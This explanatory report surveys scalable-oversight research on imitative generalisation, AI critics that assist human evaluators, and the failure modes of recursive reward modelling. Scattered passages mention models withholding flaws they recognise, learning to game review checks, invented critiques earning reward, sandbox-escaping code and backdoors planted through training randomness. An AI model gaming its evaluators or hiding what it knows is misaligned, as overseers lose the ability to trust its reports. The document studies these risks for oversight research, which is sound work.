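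Without step 3, the search could reach texts unlike any that people had judged, where the predictions of their judgements might be badly wrong. It might then select a text that people would reject. The frozen Atari reward model failed in a similar way. But the networks don't have to be right about every possible text. Christiano noted that the network predicting people's answers only has to be accurate near the current z.

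The search could also learn from people. Christiano and Barnes both suggest having people write or edit candidate texts and training a network to propose texts in the same way.

### Why people compare instead of giving probabilities

Barnes considers it unreasonable to ask people for these probabilities directly. Few people could say whether a guidebook deserves 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹. Instead, they say which of two texts, or which of two pieces of data, is more plausible, and a network turns their choices into scores, as a reward model does.

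Comparisons give only the differences between scores, but these are enough to find the best text, because adding the same amount to every log prior would not change the order of the texts.

The size of the differences is harder to recover, and it matters because the search adds the prior to the fit. With the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap between two scores reflects how consistently people choose one text over another, and doesn't directly measure how many times more probable they think it is. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 labellers prefer the wolf-like entry to the snow rule. The formula gives a gap of about 6.9, although each labeller might have put it at 11.5. With the smaller gap, the search would switch to the better-fitting snow rule after 168 photos instead of 280.

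Barnes doesn't explain how to put the two parts of the score on the same scale. Christiano suggested asking people for the ratio between two priors, which would solve the problem if they can give sensible ratios.

Richard Ngo, who had given Barnes feedback on the post, doubted that people can do this. He said they are bad at assigning priors even to simple statements, and that this is the main reason we need science. Barnes agreed that people are not necessarily good at it, but said there was nothing better to use than the best prior of a person with AI help. If such people decided that a network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. She also thought that science mostly adds data and doesn't remove the need for a prior, since infinitely many theories fit any set of observations and scientists prefer the simple and elegant ones.

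This is a fair defence of using human judgement in principle. But it assumes that people can tell when a network's assumptions are better than theirs, and it doesn't show that the numbers people produce will be accurate enough for the sum.

### What the networks learn, and what they don't

Each network makes predictions only on the kind of material it trained on. The two networks used in the search make predictions about questions from D and the texts currently being evaluated in the search. The final network makes predictions about cases from D′, after training on a random sample of them. People generalise from D to D′ while consulting z\*.

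A commenter on *Learning the prior* asked whether this only moves the problem, since the network that predicts people's answers has its own strange prior. Christiano replied that people can label as many random cases from D′ as they like, and that neural networks do fine under those conditions. Another reader pointed out that two networks with different designs would still disagree on some cases after training on the same labels. They would, but people can label more of those cases to see which network is right. Without z\*, people couldn't do this because they didn't know the answers.

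Christiano accepted that some problems would remain. The assurance still covers only average quality. He expected an image classifier trained this way to be as easy to fool with slightly altered pictures as any other. Real-world cases also change after training ends, so the original sample slowly goes out of date. He aimed to reduce the problem to ordinary robustness, where people at least know what a good answer looks like.

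The networks are also never trained to predict the true answers in D. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, worried that the network that predicts people's answers might store facts about the data in its weights, so z would contribute little. Christiano answered that storing these facts would not help the network, because it is trained only to match what a person would say after reading z.

Suppose there are 120 breeds and the guidebook has no entry for huskies. A labeller who knows nothing about breeds might give "husky" a probability of 1/120. A network that has memorised the correct label and outputs 0.99 has predicted the labeller's answer badly, and training will correct it. The only way to improve the fit to D is to change the guidebook so that a person who reads it predicts the labels better.

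If the network trained on the true labels, it could learn the snow rule and answer without using the guidebook, even if the guidebook contained a sensible description. The score would then not measure how good the description was.

This makes the final network a human simulator by design, but one that simulates better-informed people. If z\* contains what people could learn from D, the network's predictions of what they would say approximate, in Barnes's words, "how a human would answer if they'd looked at all the data in D". The network's answers will lack any information that z\* leaves out.

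### Why not just ask for an explanation?

Ngo also proposed a simpler method, in which a model is trained to predict the future and explain its reasoning. It is rewarded when the prediction is correct and penalised when the explanation seems suspicious. He asked whether imitative generalisation was really any different.

Barnes replied that the simpler method does not force the explanation to match the reasoning behind the prediction. A model could recognise huskies by the snow and write "large, fluffy and wolf-like" under every photo. On D it would get full marks for both the label and the explanation. Given a photo of a husky on grass, it could name the wrong breed and give an equally sensible explanation. Reading its explanations on D would not have revealed this problem.

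In imitative generalisation, people use the text to make predictions, and the text's score depends on how well they do. A description that sounds good but doesn't help anyone label photos gets a poor score. Seo added that the network making the final predictions doesn't write the text, so it can't tailor an explanation to each answer. The text is written first, and the same text has to work for every case.

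### A research proposal more than an algorithm

Barnes wrote that imitative generalisation had enough serious open questions to make it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". On AXRP, she said more bluntly that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work. She still thought the direction was right, because she could describe completely impractical versions that would do roughly the right thing.

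She also acknowledged that anyone who wanted to label dogs would give the labellers a book about breeds, or let them study D and make their own notes. The method is only needed when there is no such book and the patterns are too complicated for people to work out from a few examples. It also assumes that networks can imitate most human judgements when they have plenty of examples from the same distribution. If they can't, the answers will reflect the networks' weaknesses as well as people's.

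The first of Christiano's two main worries was that the method might not be competitive, because finding z and training a network to predict people's answers given z might be much harder than fitting one network directly to D. He was fairly optimistic about this because it is a concrete machine learning problem, and he expected the credit to go to whoever found a version that worked.

Christiano saw the other worry as a central philosophical issue. Someone who has read a few pages of notes won't forecast as well as someone who has practised on D for years, let alone the best network. To do better, he wanted z to be as large as a library, so people would need a way to judge the plausibility of a text they could never read in full.

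These questions were still open in 2026. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method. In June of that year, a commenter on that work called imitative generalisation theoretically promising but "underspecified", and knew of no experiments on it.

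## Do AI assistants make human evaluators more accurate?

The first layer of recursive reward modelling, where one assistant helps a person judge another model's work, is simple enough to test. Several experiments show that assistants help people find more flaws. Whether people's final judgements become more accurate depends on what the assistant shows them and how much practice they have had. Very few researchers have trained a model on assisted judgements and measured whether the model improved.

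An assistant can help an evaluator find more flaws and still make the evaluator less accurate. Suppose an evaluator must accept or reject 100 answers, of which 30 are flawed. Working alone, the evaluator rejects 15 of the flawed answers and 5 of the sound ones, so 80 decisions are right. With an assistant that objects to almost everything, the evaluator might reject 24 flawed answers but also 20 sound ones, so only 74 decisions are right.

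More accurate judgements do not guarantee a better model. Random mistakes mostly average out over thousands of comparisons, but a reward model learns any mistake that evaluators make consistently. An assistant that prevents many random mistakes but introduces a consistent one could raise the evaluators' accuracy and still make the trained model worse.

### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise short summaries, each covering one aspect of a story or article. One summary placed a story about a king called Steve in a medieval kingdom, and a useful critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

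Evaluators had to list every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could use, edit or ignore. The assisted evaluators listed about 50% more flaws in about the same time. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious.

Assisted evaluators might simply have accepted bad critiques. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. Assisted evaluators found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for evaluators working alone. The people who had written the summaries judged 71% of the assisted evaluators' critiques valid, close to the 73% without assistance. Assisted evaluators gave more critiques overall, however. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

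Assistance also lowered evaluators' average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody had an independent measure of the summaries' quality, so the lower ratings could be more accurate or too severe.

The team had first tried a more direct test of accuracy, comparing evaluators' choices between two summaries with the verdict of five unassisted people. Human-written critiques made the choices more accurate, but model-written critiques produced a small improvement that could have been chance. The team dropped the design because it needed too much labelling. The 50% figure is therefore about finding flaws. The project found no clear benefit from model-written critiques when people chose between two answers, which is the kind of judgement a reward model usually learns from.

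### Flaws that a model recognises but does not state

An assistant can help only with the flaws it describes. Saunders and colleagues also trained their models to judge whether a summary had any flaws, so they could compare the models' ability to recognise flaws with their ability to describe them.

For each question, a model wrote two summaries. In one test, the researchers kept the summary that the model itself scored as less likely to be flawed. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged how serious the critiques were, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious one. They then compared the quality of the summaries that each test had kept:

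gap = quality when the model's own score chooses − quality when its critiques choose

A positive gap suggests that the model's score reflects problems its critiques leave out. The gap was positive for summaries and stayed about the same as models got larger. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques but were also better at recognising weak summaries.

On artificial tasks, the gap was positive for a logic puzzle but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for reading-comprehension questions. It can be negative because a checker, either a person or a program that knows the answer, throws out invalid critiques but doesn't check the model's own score.

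A positive gap may mean that the model has identified a specific flaw and failed to mention it, or its score may be based on clues such as writing style, which can predict a weak summary without showing what is wrong with it. In either case, an evaluator who reads only the critiques misses information that the model has.

These models had learned by imitating critiques that people wrote. Saunders and colleagues thought reinforcement learning might improve them, and wanted to try harder tasks with more objective answers, such as code. A later OpenAI project used reinforcement learning and tried such tasks.

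### Critics for code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. Checking whether a critique has missed something is hard when nobody knows what the bugs are, so they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The programmers also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

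The same programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The critic learned from these rankings through ordinary reward modelling.

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include imaginary ones. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

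reward model's score + w × number of passages criticised

A larger w favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training feedback.

The critic caught many more of the inserted bugs than programmers who reviewed the code alone, although the programmers typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. On errors ChatGPT made naturally, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python and came from the group that supplied ChatGPT's training feedback. That makes them the right comparison for providing such feedback, though better code reviewers surely exist.

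In another test, programmers started from the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added any. Their reviews covered no more of the serious problems than the critic's own but contained fewer imaginary bugs, so the programmers' main contribution was filtering out false alarms. People working alone covered fewer of the serious problems and reported fewer imaginary bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with the critic's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

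McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that one evaluator had rated "flawless". Most of these weren't about code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the example with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" examples without critiques, only 6% got similarly poor ratings.

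The 24% comes only from examples in which the critic had reported a problem, so it does not show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at spotting problems. Suppose that 6 in every 100 examples are bad and the critic objects to 25 of the 100, including all 6 bad ones. Reviewers who saw only those 25 and ignored the critiques would still find problems in 6 of them, or 24%. The result shows that the critic helps people find bad training examples, but not how much of this comes from choosing which examples to review and how much from explaining what is wrong with them.

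### Whether final judgements improve

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) measured people's final answers. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants answered alone, then questioned a language model and answered again. The researchers chose questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four, and told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

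People answered correctly about 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, but copying the model's direct answers would have scored 75%. The conversations gave people some ability to recognise the model's mistakes, but not enough to match its accuracy. The odds participants assigned to the model's answer typically rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right, and by a factor of about 2.2 even when it was wrong.

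Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. The arguments made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but gave no clear advantage overall. In a second study, people checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching the web, and some also got research guidance from GPT-4. The guidance did not help overall. After their research, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

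In a more encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer factual questions correctly if they went beyond a single exchange with the model. They suspect that many participants simply gave their own answer when they knew it and copied the model's when they didn't.

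Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and a person knows the answer to 20% of the questions. If the person answers those and copies the model on the rest, they are right on 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 80% of the questions without evaluating any of the model's answers. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same person gets 96%, so the advantage over always copying the model falls from five points to one. We may therefore learn little about supervising a strong model from a successful experiment with a weak one.

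In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, found a way for people to improve on an AI fact-checker that was more accurate than they were. They asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. The fact-checker ran 50 times on each sentence, each time searching the web, quoting evidence, explaining its reasoning and giving a verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

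The AI was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people did better, with 71.3% against the AI's 60.5%. These sentences made up 14.6% of the set, so letting people decide them raised overall accuracy by

0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

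This took the total from 87.7% to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine forms of AI help, each with a different group of people. On the 280 hard sentences, people without help were right 69.3% of the time. Showing people the search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised this to 73.3%. No other form of help produced a statistically significant overall improvement. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and worse on those it had got wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

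| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |

The small improvement in cases where the AI was wrong could be due to chance, but the evidence did not appear to mislead people. In a further round, majority votes by people who had seen the evidence raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%.

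Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice, because the unassisted votes were from an earlier round and many of the same people could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Showing people evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The 73.3% result is better evidence that assistance works, because the groups it compares took part at the same time. Careful human raters provided the correct labels, so the experiment covers only errors that people can find.

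Majority voting works best when people make different mistakes, and a shared assistant may lead them all to make the same one. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small test in which four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Their agreement alone doesn't show whether the critique helped them see the paper's real strengths and weaknesses or drew all four to the same points.

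### Whether assisted judgements train a better model

McAleese and colleagues described the experiment that would settle this question for code. Researchers would train one coding model on feedback from people with a critic and another on feedback from people without one, then compare the two. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They acknowledged that this assumption could be false if critics introduced consistent errors of their own.

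An earlier OpenAI project had trained a model on assisted judgements. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to summarise novels far longer than it could read at once. A program divided each book into short passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book.

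Evaluators compared two versions of a summary at a time. Above the lowest level, they judged each version against the shorter summaries it was based on and didn't read the original text. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting data from people who had read the whole book would cost more than 50 times as much per example.

To test the models, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's. The best model scored 6 out of 7 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 on more than 15%. Its summaries were on average much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

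Some errors came from the way the program divided the task. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model had only this passage as input and summarized it as a marriage proposal. An evaluator who compares higher-level summaries with the one containing this mistake cannot notice it.

The largest model did better after reinforcement learning on these comparisons than after only imitating summaries people had written, although it also got more data. This shows that assisted judgements can provide a useful training signal. The researchers did not train a model on judgements by people who had read the book, so we don't know whether assisted judgements are as good. Training on every level of the summaries was no better than training on one group of about a dozen passages and the summary that combined them. The last large model trained on every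 level was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Models can now read an entire novel at once, so they no longer need to summarise it in pieces. But a person still needs hours to read the novel, so summaries of its parts are still useful when comparing two summaries of the whole book.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, used critiques to train a model and measured the result, but without human evaluators. A small model criticised a larger one that was better at the task. This matters for recursive reward modelling because people might find it easier to trust a weaker assistant. The method repeats five steps:

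1. The strong model answers each training question eight times.
2. The weak model criticises each answer.
3. The strong model revises its answer after reading the critique.
4. A filter keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
5. The strong model learns to predict each next word, without seeing the critique, as it would if it could see it.

Step 5 reduces the divergence between two sets of predictions from the same model:

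KL(predictions without the critique ‖ predictions with the critique)

Jin and colleagues first tested the critiques without any training. After the strong model revised its answers, its single-answer accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on hard science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following exact instructions.

They also used known answers to pick out a good critique, which had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a misleading critique, which had turned a right answer into a wrong one. They then applied each to a whole batch of answers. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was right.

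| Critiques used | Science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A separate critique for each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| One good critique for all 16 answers | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| One misleading critique for all 16 answers | 83.3% | 88.0% |

Misleading critiques eliminated the gain on science questions. With four attempts instead of 16, they cut the score from 74.8% without revision to 68.2%. But on following instructions, even misleading critiques left the model about 10 points ahead of its unrevised answers, which suggests that much of the gain came from having a second attempt. The comparison didn't test the strong model revising its answer without a critique, so the effect of the critique is hard to separate from the effect of the second attempt.

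The 16-attempt scores can also be misleading because the science questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. A method can therefore raise its score by making its answers more varied, without making any single answer more reliable.

After training, the strong model no longer needed critiques. Its average accuracy on following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. Its accuracy on 121 science questions kept out of training rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The 42.7% peak was chosen using the same questions that measured the improvement.

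The results show that critiques from a weaker model can help train a stronger one. But the filter in step 4 requires a way to check whether the revised answer is correct. There is no answer key for a novel or a research plan, so a person would have to judge the revision, and developers would again face the problem the assistant was meant to solve.

### Where people remain in training

Developers now use models as graders in several ways. Jin and colleagues list models that judge answers against written principles, models that grade their own answers, and critics that look for mistakes people might miss. Jain and colleagues note that people currently help train and evaluate AI raters. If such a rater scores another model's answers by itself, people influence the scores only indirectly. Recursive reward modelling still needs people to judge some of the work themselves.

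OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was starting to add critics like CriticGPT to its process for collecting human feedback. A person still gives the rating after reading the critique. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported in October 2026 no documented case of a frontier developer using such oversight methods in production. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with this because it described work that was just beginning.

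AI critics are now routinely used outside training to review code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's automated reviewer as one of several checks on code from models that people cannot assume are trustworthy. In a talk with the same title, Maja Trębacz (2025), who had also worked on CriticGPT, reported that the system reviewed every change proposed to OpenAI's internal code, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The system worked much better when it could see the whole codebase instead of only the change, whereas CriticGPT had been tested on short pieces of code.

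ZenML's *Deploying agentic code review at scale with GPT-5-Codex*, a summary of OpenAI's account, says the company's developers changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. This suggests many comments were useful, but it does not measure how many bugs both the developer and the reviewer missed. The reviewer is also part of the same model that writes code, so it may miss the same bugs it introduces. Trębacz warned that developers could rely on the reviewer too much and that models could learn to game its checks.

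## When would recursive reward modelling break down?

Recursive reward modelling works only if four conditions hold. Judging a result with an assistant's help has to be easier than producing it. The evaluation has to cover everything people care about. Mistakes at one level must not grow as they pass to the next. The model in training must not learn to exploit the evaluator and the assistant together.

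### Is checking easier than doing?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike again cites the belief that P ≠ NP, meaning that some solutions are quick to check but slow to find. He also points out that football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and that buyers can compare two phones without being able to build either. Similarly, he notes that a company would be impractical to run if judging an employee's work took as long as doing it.

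He compares supervising research most closely to peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of them.

Much of that agreement could arise by chance. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). At 77% agreement, each committee rejects nearly half of the papers the other accepts (11.5% of all papers, out of 25%). The reviews are still informative and take about a hundredth of the effort, which is Leike's main point. But two committees can also agree because they missed the same error.

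Leike also gives exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether a file of scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks it matters that checking is not always easier than solving. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP covers only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP implies only that some of those are harder to solve than to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes instead of running forever. Writing one is easy, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts.

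One commenter replied that this matters little when delegating work. If you ask for a program that halts and can't tell whether the result does, you can send it back and ask for one that more obviously halts. Another commenter's example shows why this often works. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also provides the two primes, checking is easy. Leike and colleagues use the same remedy when they ask models to explain their answers.

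Sending work back can mean losing good work, because some of it has no explanation that people can follow. Leike imagines a model whose code depends on a reliable hunch that a certain number is prime. The assistant flags the lack of evidence, and the evaluator rejects the code even if the hunch is right. People may then have to use slower code or do the task themselves. Leike thinks this drawback might be tolerable for alignment research, which doesn't have to compete in a market.

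Wentworth's deeper objection is that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every hidden flaw. Certifying that software is secure, by contrast, means ruling out every possible attack, and an adversary will look for one that the checker missed.

The first commenter agreed that finding a vulnerability can be very hard, but said that confirming one is usually easy once somebody has pointed it out. In recursive reward modelling, pointing out vulnerabilities is the assistants' job. The commenter had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown where to look.

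This answers only half of the objection. As a third commenter noted, people eventually want the AI's assurance that the code does what they intended, and a reason to believe it. Fixing each flaw the assistant finds improves the code. But when the assistant stops finding flaws, that is reassuring only if it would have found any serious flaw that remained.

Wentworth also doubted that people can always recognise a flaw when someone points it out. He cited juries, which hear each lawyer attack the other's case and still have a reputation for unreliable verdicts. Another commenter said juries might be unreliable for other reasons, such as unclear instructions. The experiments by Recchia and colleagues partly support Wentworth's doubt, since people who questioned a language model often moved towards its answers even when those answers were wrong.

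The first commenter suggested looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm once someone has pointed them out. Software is a good place to look because a successful attack proves that the flaw is real. This would test the assumption on the tasks that matter, which neither P versus NP nor the halting problem can do.

However, evaluators have to run the software to attack it, and they may not always be able to do that safely. Leike considers it an open question how much easier checking remains without feedback from the real world. If a program might contain code designed to break out of its test environment, people have to review it before they run it. He thinks rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

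How hard a result is to check also depends on which model produced it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-4o on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. Errors by weak models were easier to detect than errors by strong ones. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers too, although the relationship varied with problem difficulty. An assistant therefore can't be too much weaker than the model it helps to judge, even if checking is easier than solving.

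### What the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. Anthropic's paper is called *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied. Checking one choice of values is quick, but there are 2ⁿ choices to search.

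The hypothesis said that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, summarised the new result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time is

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent now grows slightly more slowly than n. This is still far from polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

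The improvement is tiny at any realistic size. If the constant hidden by the O were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for a million variables would be about 967,000 instead of 1,000,000, and older algorithms already do better than that. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even an improved version would beat the best older algorithms only above about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

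Most theoretical results that relied on the hypothesis also survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, base them on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. It rules out solving 3-SAT in about 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. Another example is the problem of finding a round trip through all n towns on a map where roads meet only at towns. The refuted hypothesis ruled out any algorithm for this problem whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, and the older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49.

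The narrowing also applies beyond 3-SAT. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, considers an idealised computer that can guess a solution and then check it. If this takes t steps, the new algorithms let an ordinary computer do the same job in a number of steps whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than t.

The events of October also weaken one reason for believing P ≠ NP. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the same blog as Fortnow's, reproduces its author's notes from two years earlier, which give two reasons for the belief. The first is that many people have failed to find a fast algorithm for problems like 3-SAT. The second is that such an algorithm would make every problem in NP fast to solve. Researchers had also failed to find significantly faster algorithms for 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths, and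 widely believed that none existed, but faster algorithms for both appeared in October 2026. Failed attempts by human researchers are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be, but the second reason is unaffected.

The analogy with P versus NP never gave recursive reward modelling much support, so the method loses little if the analogy fails. P ≠ NP is a claim about the hardest cases of formal problems as they grow without limit. Neither a proof of that claim nor an impractically slow algorithm proving P = NP would show whether a person with an assistant can judge a research plan.

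How people checked the refutation is more relevant. OpenAI's AI-written proof came with a proof of a slightly weaker bound in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Within two days, researchers had posted simpler proofs. Leike had given a theorem prover as an example of an AI system whose work people could use safely, because a program can check it. No program can check a research plan or a novel in this way.

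### What the evaluation leaves out

The assistants' reports may together leave out something that matters, even if each one is accurate. Leike and colleagues list harmful side effects among the problems they want reward modelling to solve. Training won't teach a model to avoid damage unrelated to its goal, even irreversible damage, unless the reward discourages it. People can in theory teach the reward model to penalise any such damage, but the evaluator or an assistant has to notice it first.

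When effort is limited, leaving an aspect of the work out of the evaluation is worse than just failing to improve it. Suppose a model has 100 units of effort to divide between five aspects of a novel, and the value of each aspect is the square root of the effort spent on it. Assistants check four of the aspects, and nobody checks the fifth, originality.

| How the model divides its effort | Value of the four checked aspects | Value of all five |
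|---|---|---|
| 20 on each of the five | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| 25 on each checked aspect, 0 on originality | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Training on the four checked aspects moves the model from the first row to the second, which raises its score by 12% but makes the novel 11% worse. In this example, readers can lose at most the value of originality. If the unchecked aspect were a drug's safety, the harm from neglecting it could far outweigh the other improvements.

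The evaluator can catch an omission in two ways. The first is to look at the whole result, notice what is wrong and add an assistant to check for it. This works when a novel is dull, but not when harm appears years later or no one knows how to look for it. The second, suggested by Leike and colleagues, is to train a model to point out what the list of checks leaves out. Training that model depends on people recognising good suggestions, which is easier than thinking of them, but they can't do this if the consequence of the omission is too obscure for them to recognise.

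Leike gives the example of a hidden backdoor that an attacker can plant in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. An evaluator who had never heard of this attack could approve training code that contained it, because they would see no reason to check where the random numbers came from.

He also observes that markets with little regulation tend to fill with poor products when buyers can't judge quality. Nutritional supplements, for example, often lack the claimed benefits or contain contaminants, which buyers could detect only with expensive laboratory equipment. Sellers therefore compete on what buyers can see. Training a model on an incomplete evaluation similarly rewards what the evaluation measures, and the model can adapt much faster than a market does.

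### Do errors shrink or grow from level to level?

Each level of recursive reward modelling adds some mistakes of its own and inherits some from the assistants below. Let e(k) be the share of judgements that are wrong at level k. Suppose each level adds two percentage points of error, and passes on a multiple, a, of the error from the level below:

e(k) = 0.02 + a × e(k−1), with e(0) = 0

If a is below 1, the error settles at 0.02 / (1 − a). If a is 1 or more, the error keeps growing until the formula no longer applies, since at most 100% of judgements can be wrong.

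| Multiple passed on (a) | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 0.9 | 2.0% | 5.4% | 8.2% | 13.0% |
| 1.2 | 2.0% | 7.3% | 14.9% | 51.9% |

With a = 0.5, the error is hardly higher after ten levels than after three. With a = 0.9, it eventually settles at 20%, which may be too high to be useful. With a = 1.2, more than half the judgements are wrong by level ten, but the error is only about 15% after five levels, the most that Leike thought many tasks might need. A scheme that would eventually fail could therefore work for enough levels to be useful, which is all Leike claims.

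The value of a depends on how many assistants the evaluator relies on and how often their errors make the final judgement wrong. Suppose each judgement draws on reports from three assistants, and an error in any one report has a chance c of making the judgement wrong. When errors are rare, a is about 3c, so it stays below 1 only if the evaluator still judges correctly in more than two thirds of the cases where an assistant makes an error. Adding assistants makes the evaluation more complete, but each one is another possible source of error.

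Some errors get through every time, like the mistaken marriage proposal in OpenAI's book-summary project. Evaluators who can check the original text are much more likely to catch them.

Developers could estimate c by planting errors in assistants' reports and counting how often the evaluator's final choice changes. Leike proposed a similar method for measuring assistance, in which researchers make some responses better or worse and see whether people notice. However, the estimate would apply only to errors like the planted ones. The toy formula also assumes that a stays the same at every level, but the finding that strong models' errors are harder to detect suggests that a could rise as models improve.

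A few studies have tested more than one level of checking. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) examined whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether judging that judgement is easier still. People answered exam-style questions, others criticised the answers, and others criticised the critiques. Accuracy tended to rise at each step, even in comparisons with majority votes, which controlled for the extra effort. The gains were less consistent when AI models filled every role. The study gives some support to the idea that checking gets easier at each level, but it didn't test questions without known answers or train a model on the resulting judgements.

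*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) did use a second level of checking in training. DeepSeek trained one model to find problems in mathematical proofs and give each proof a score. This checker could earn full reward on a bad proof by giving the right score, even if it invented the problems it reported. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the reported problems were real, and used its verdicts in the checker's reward. The average quality of the checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate.

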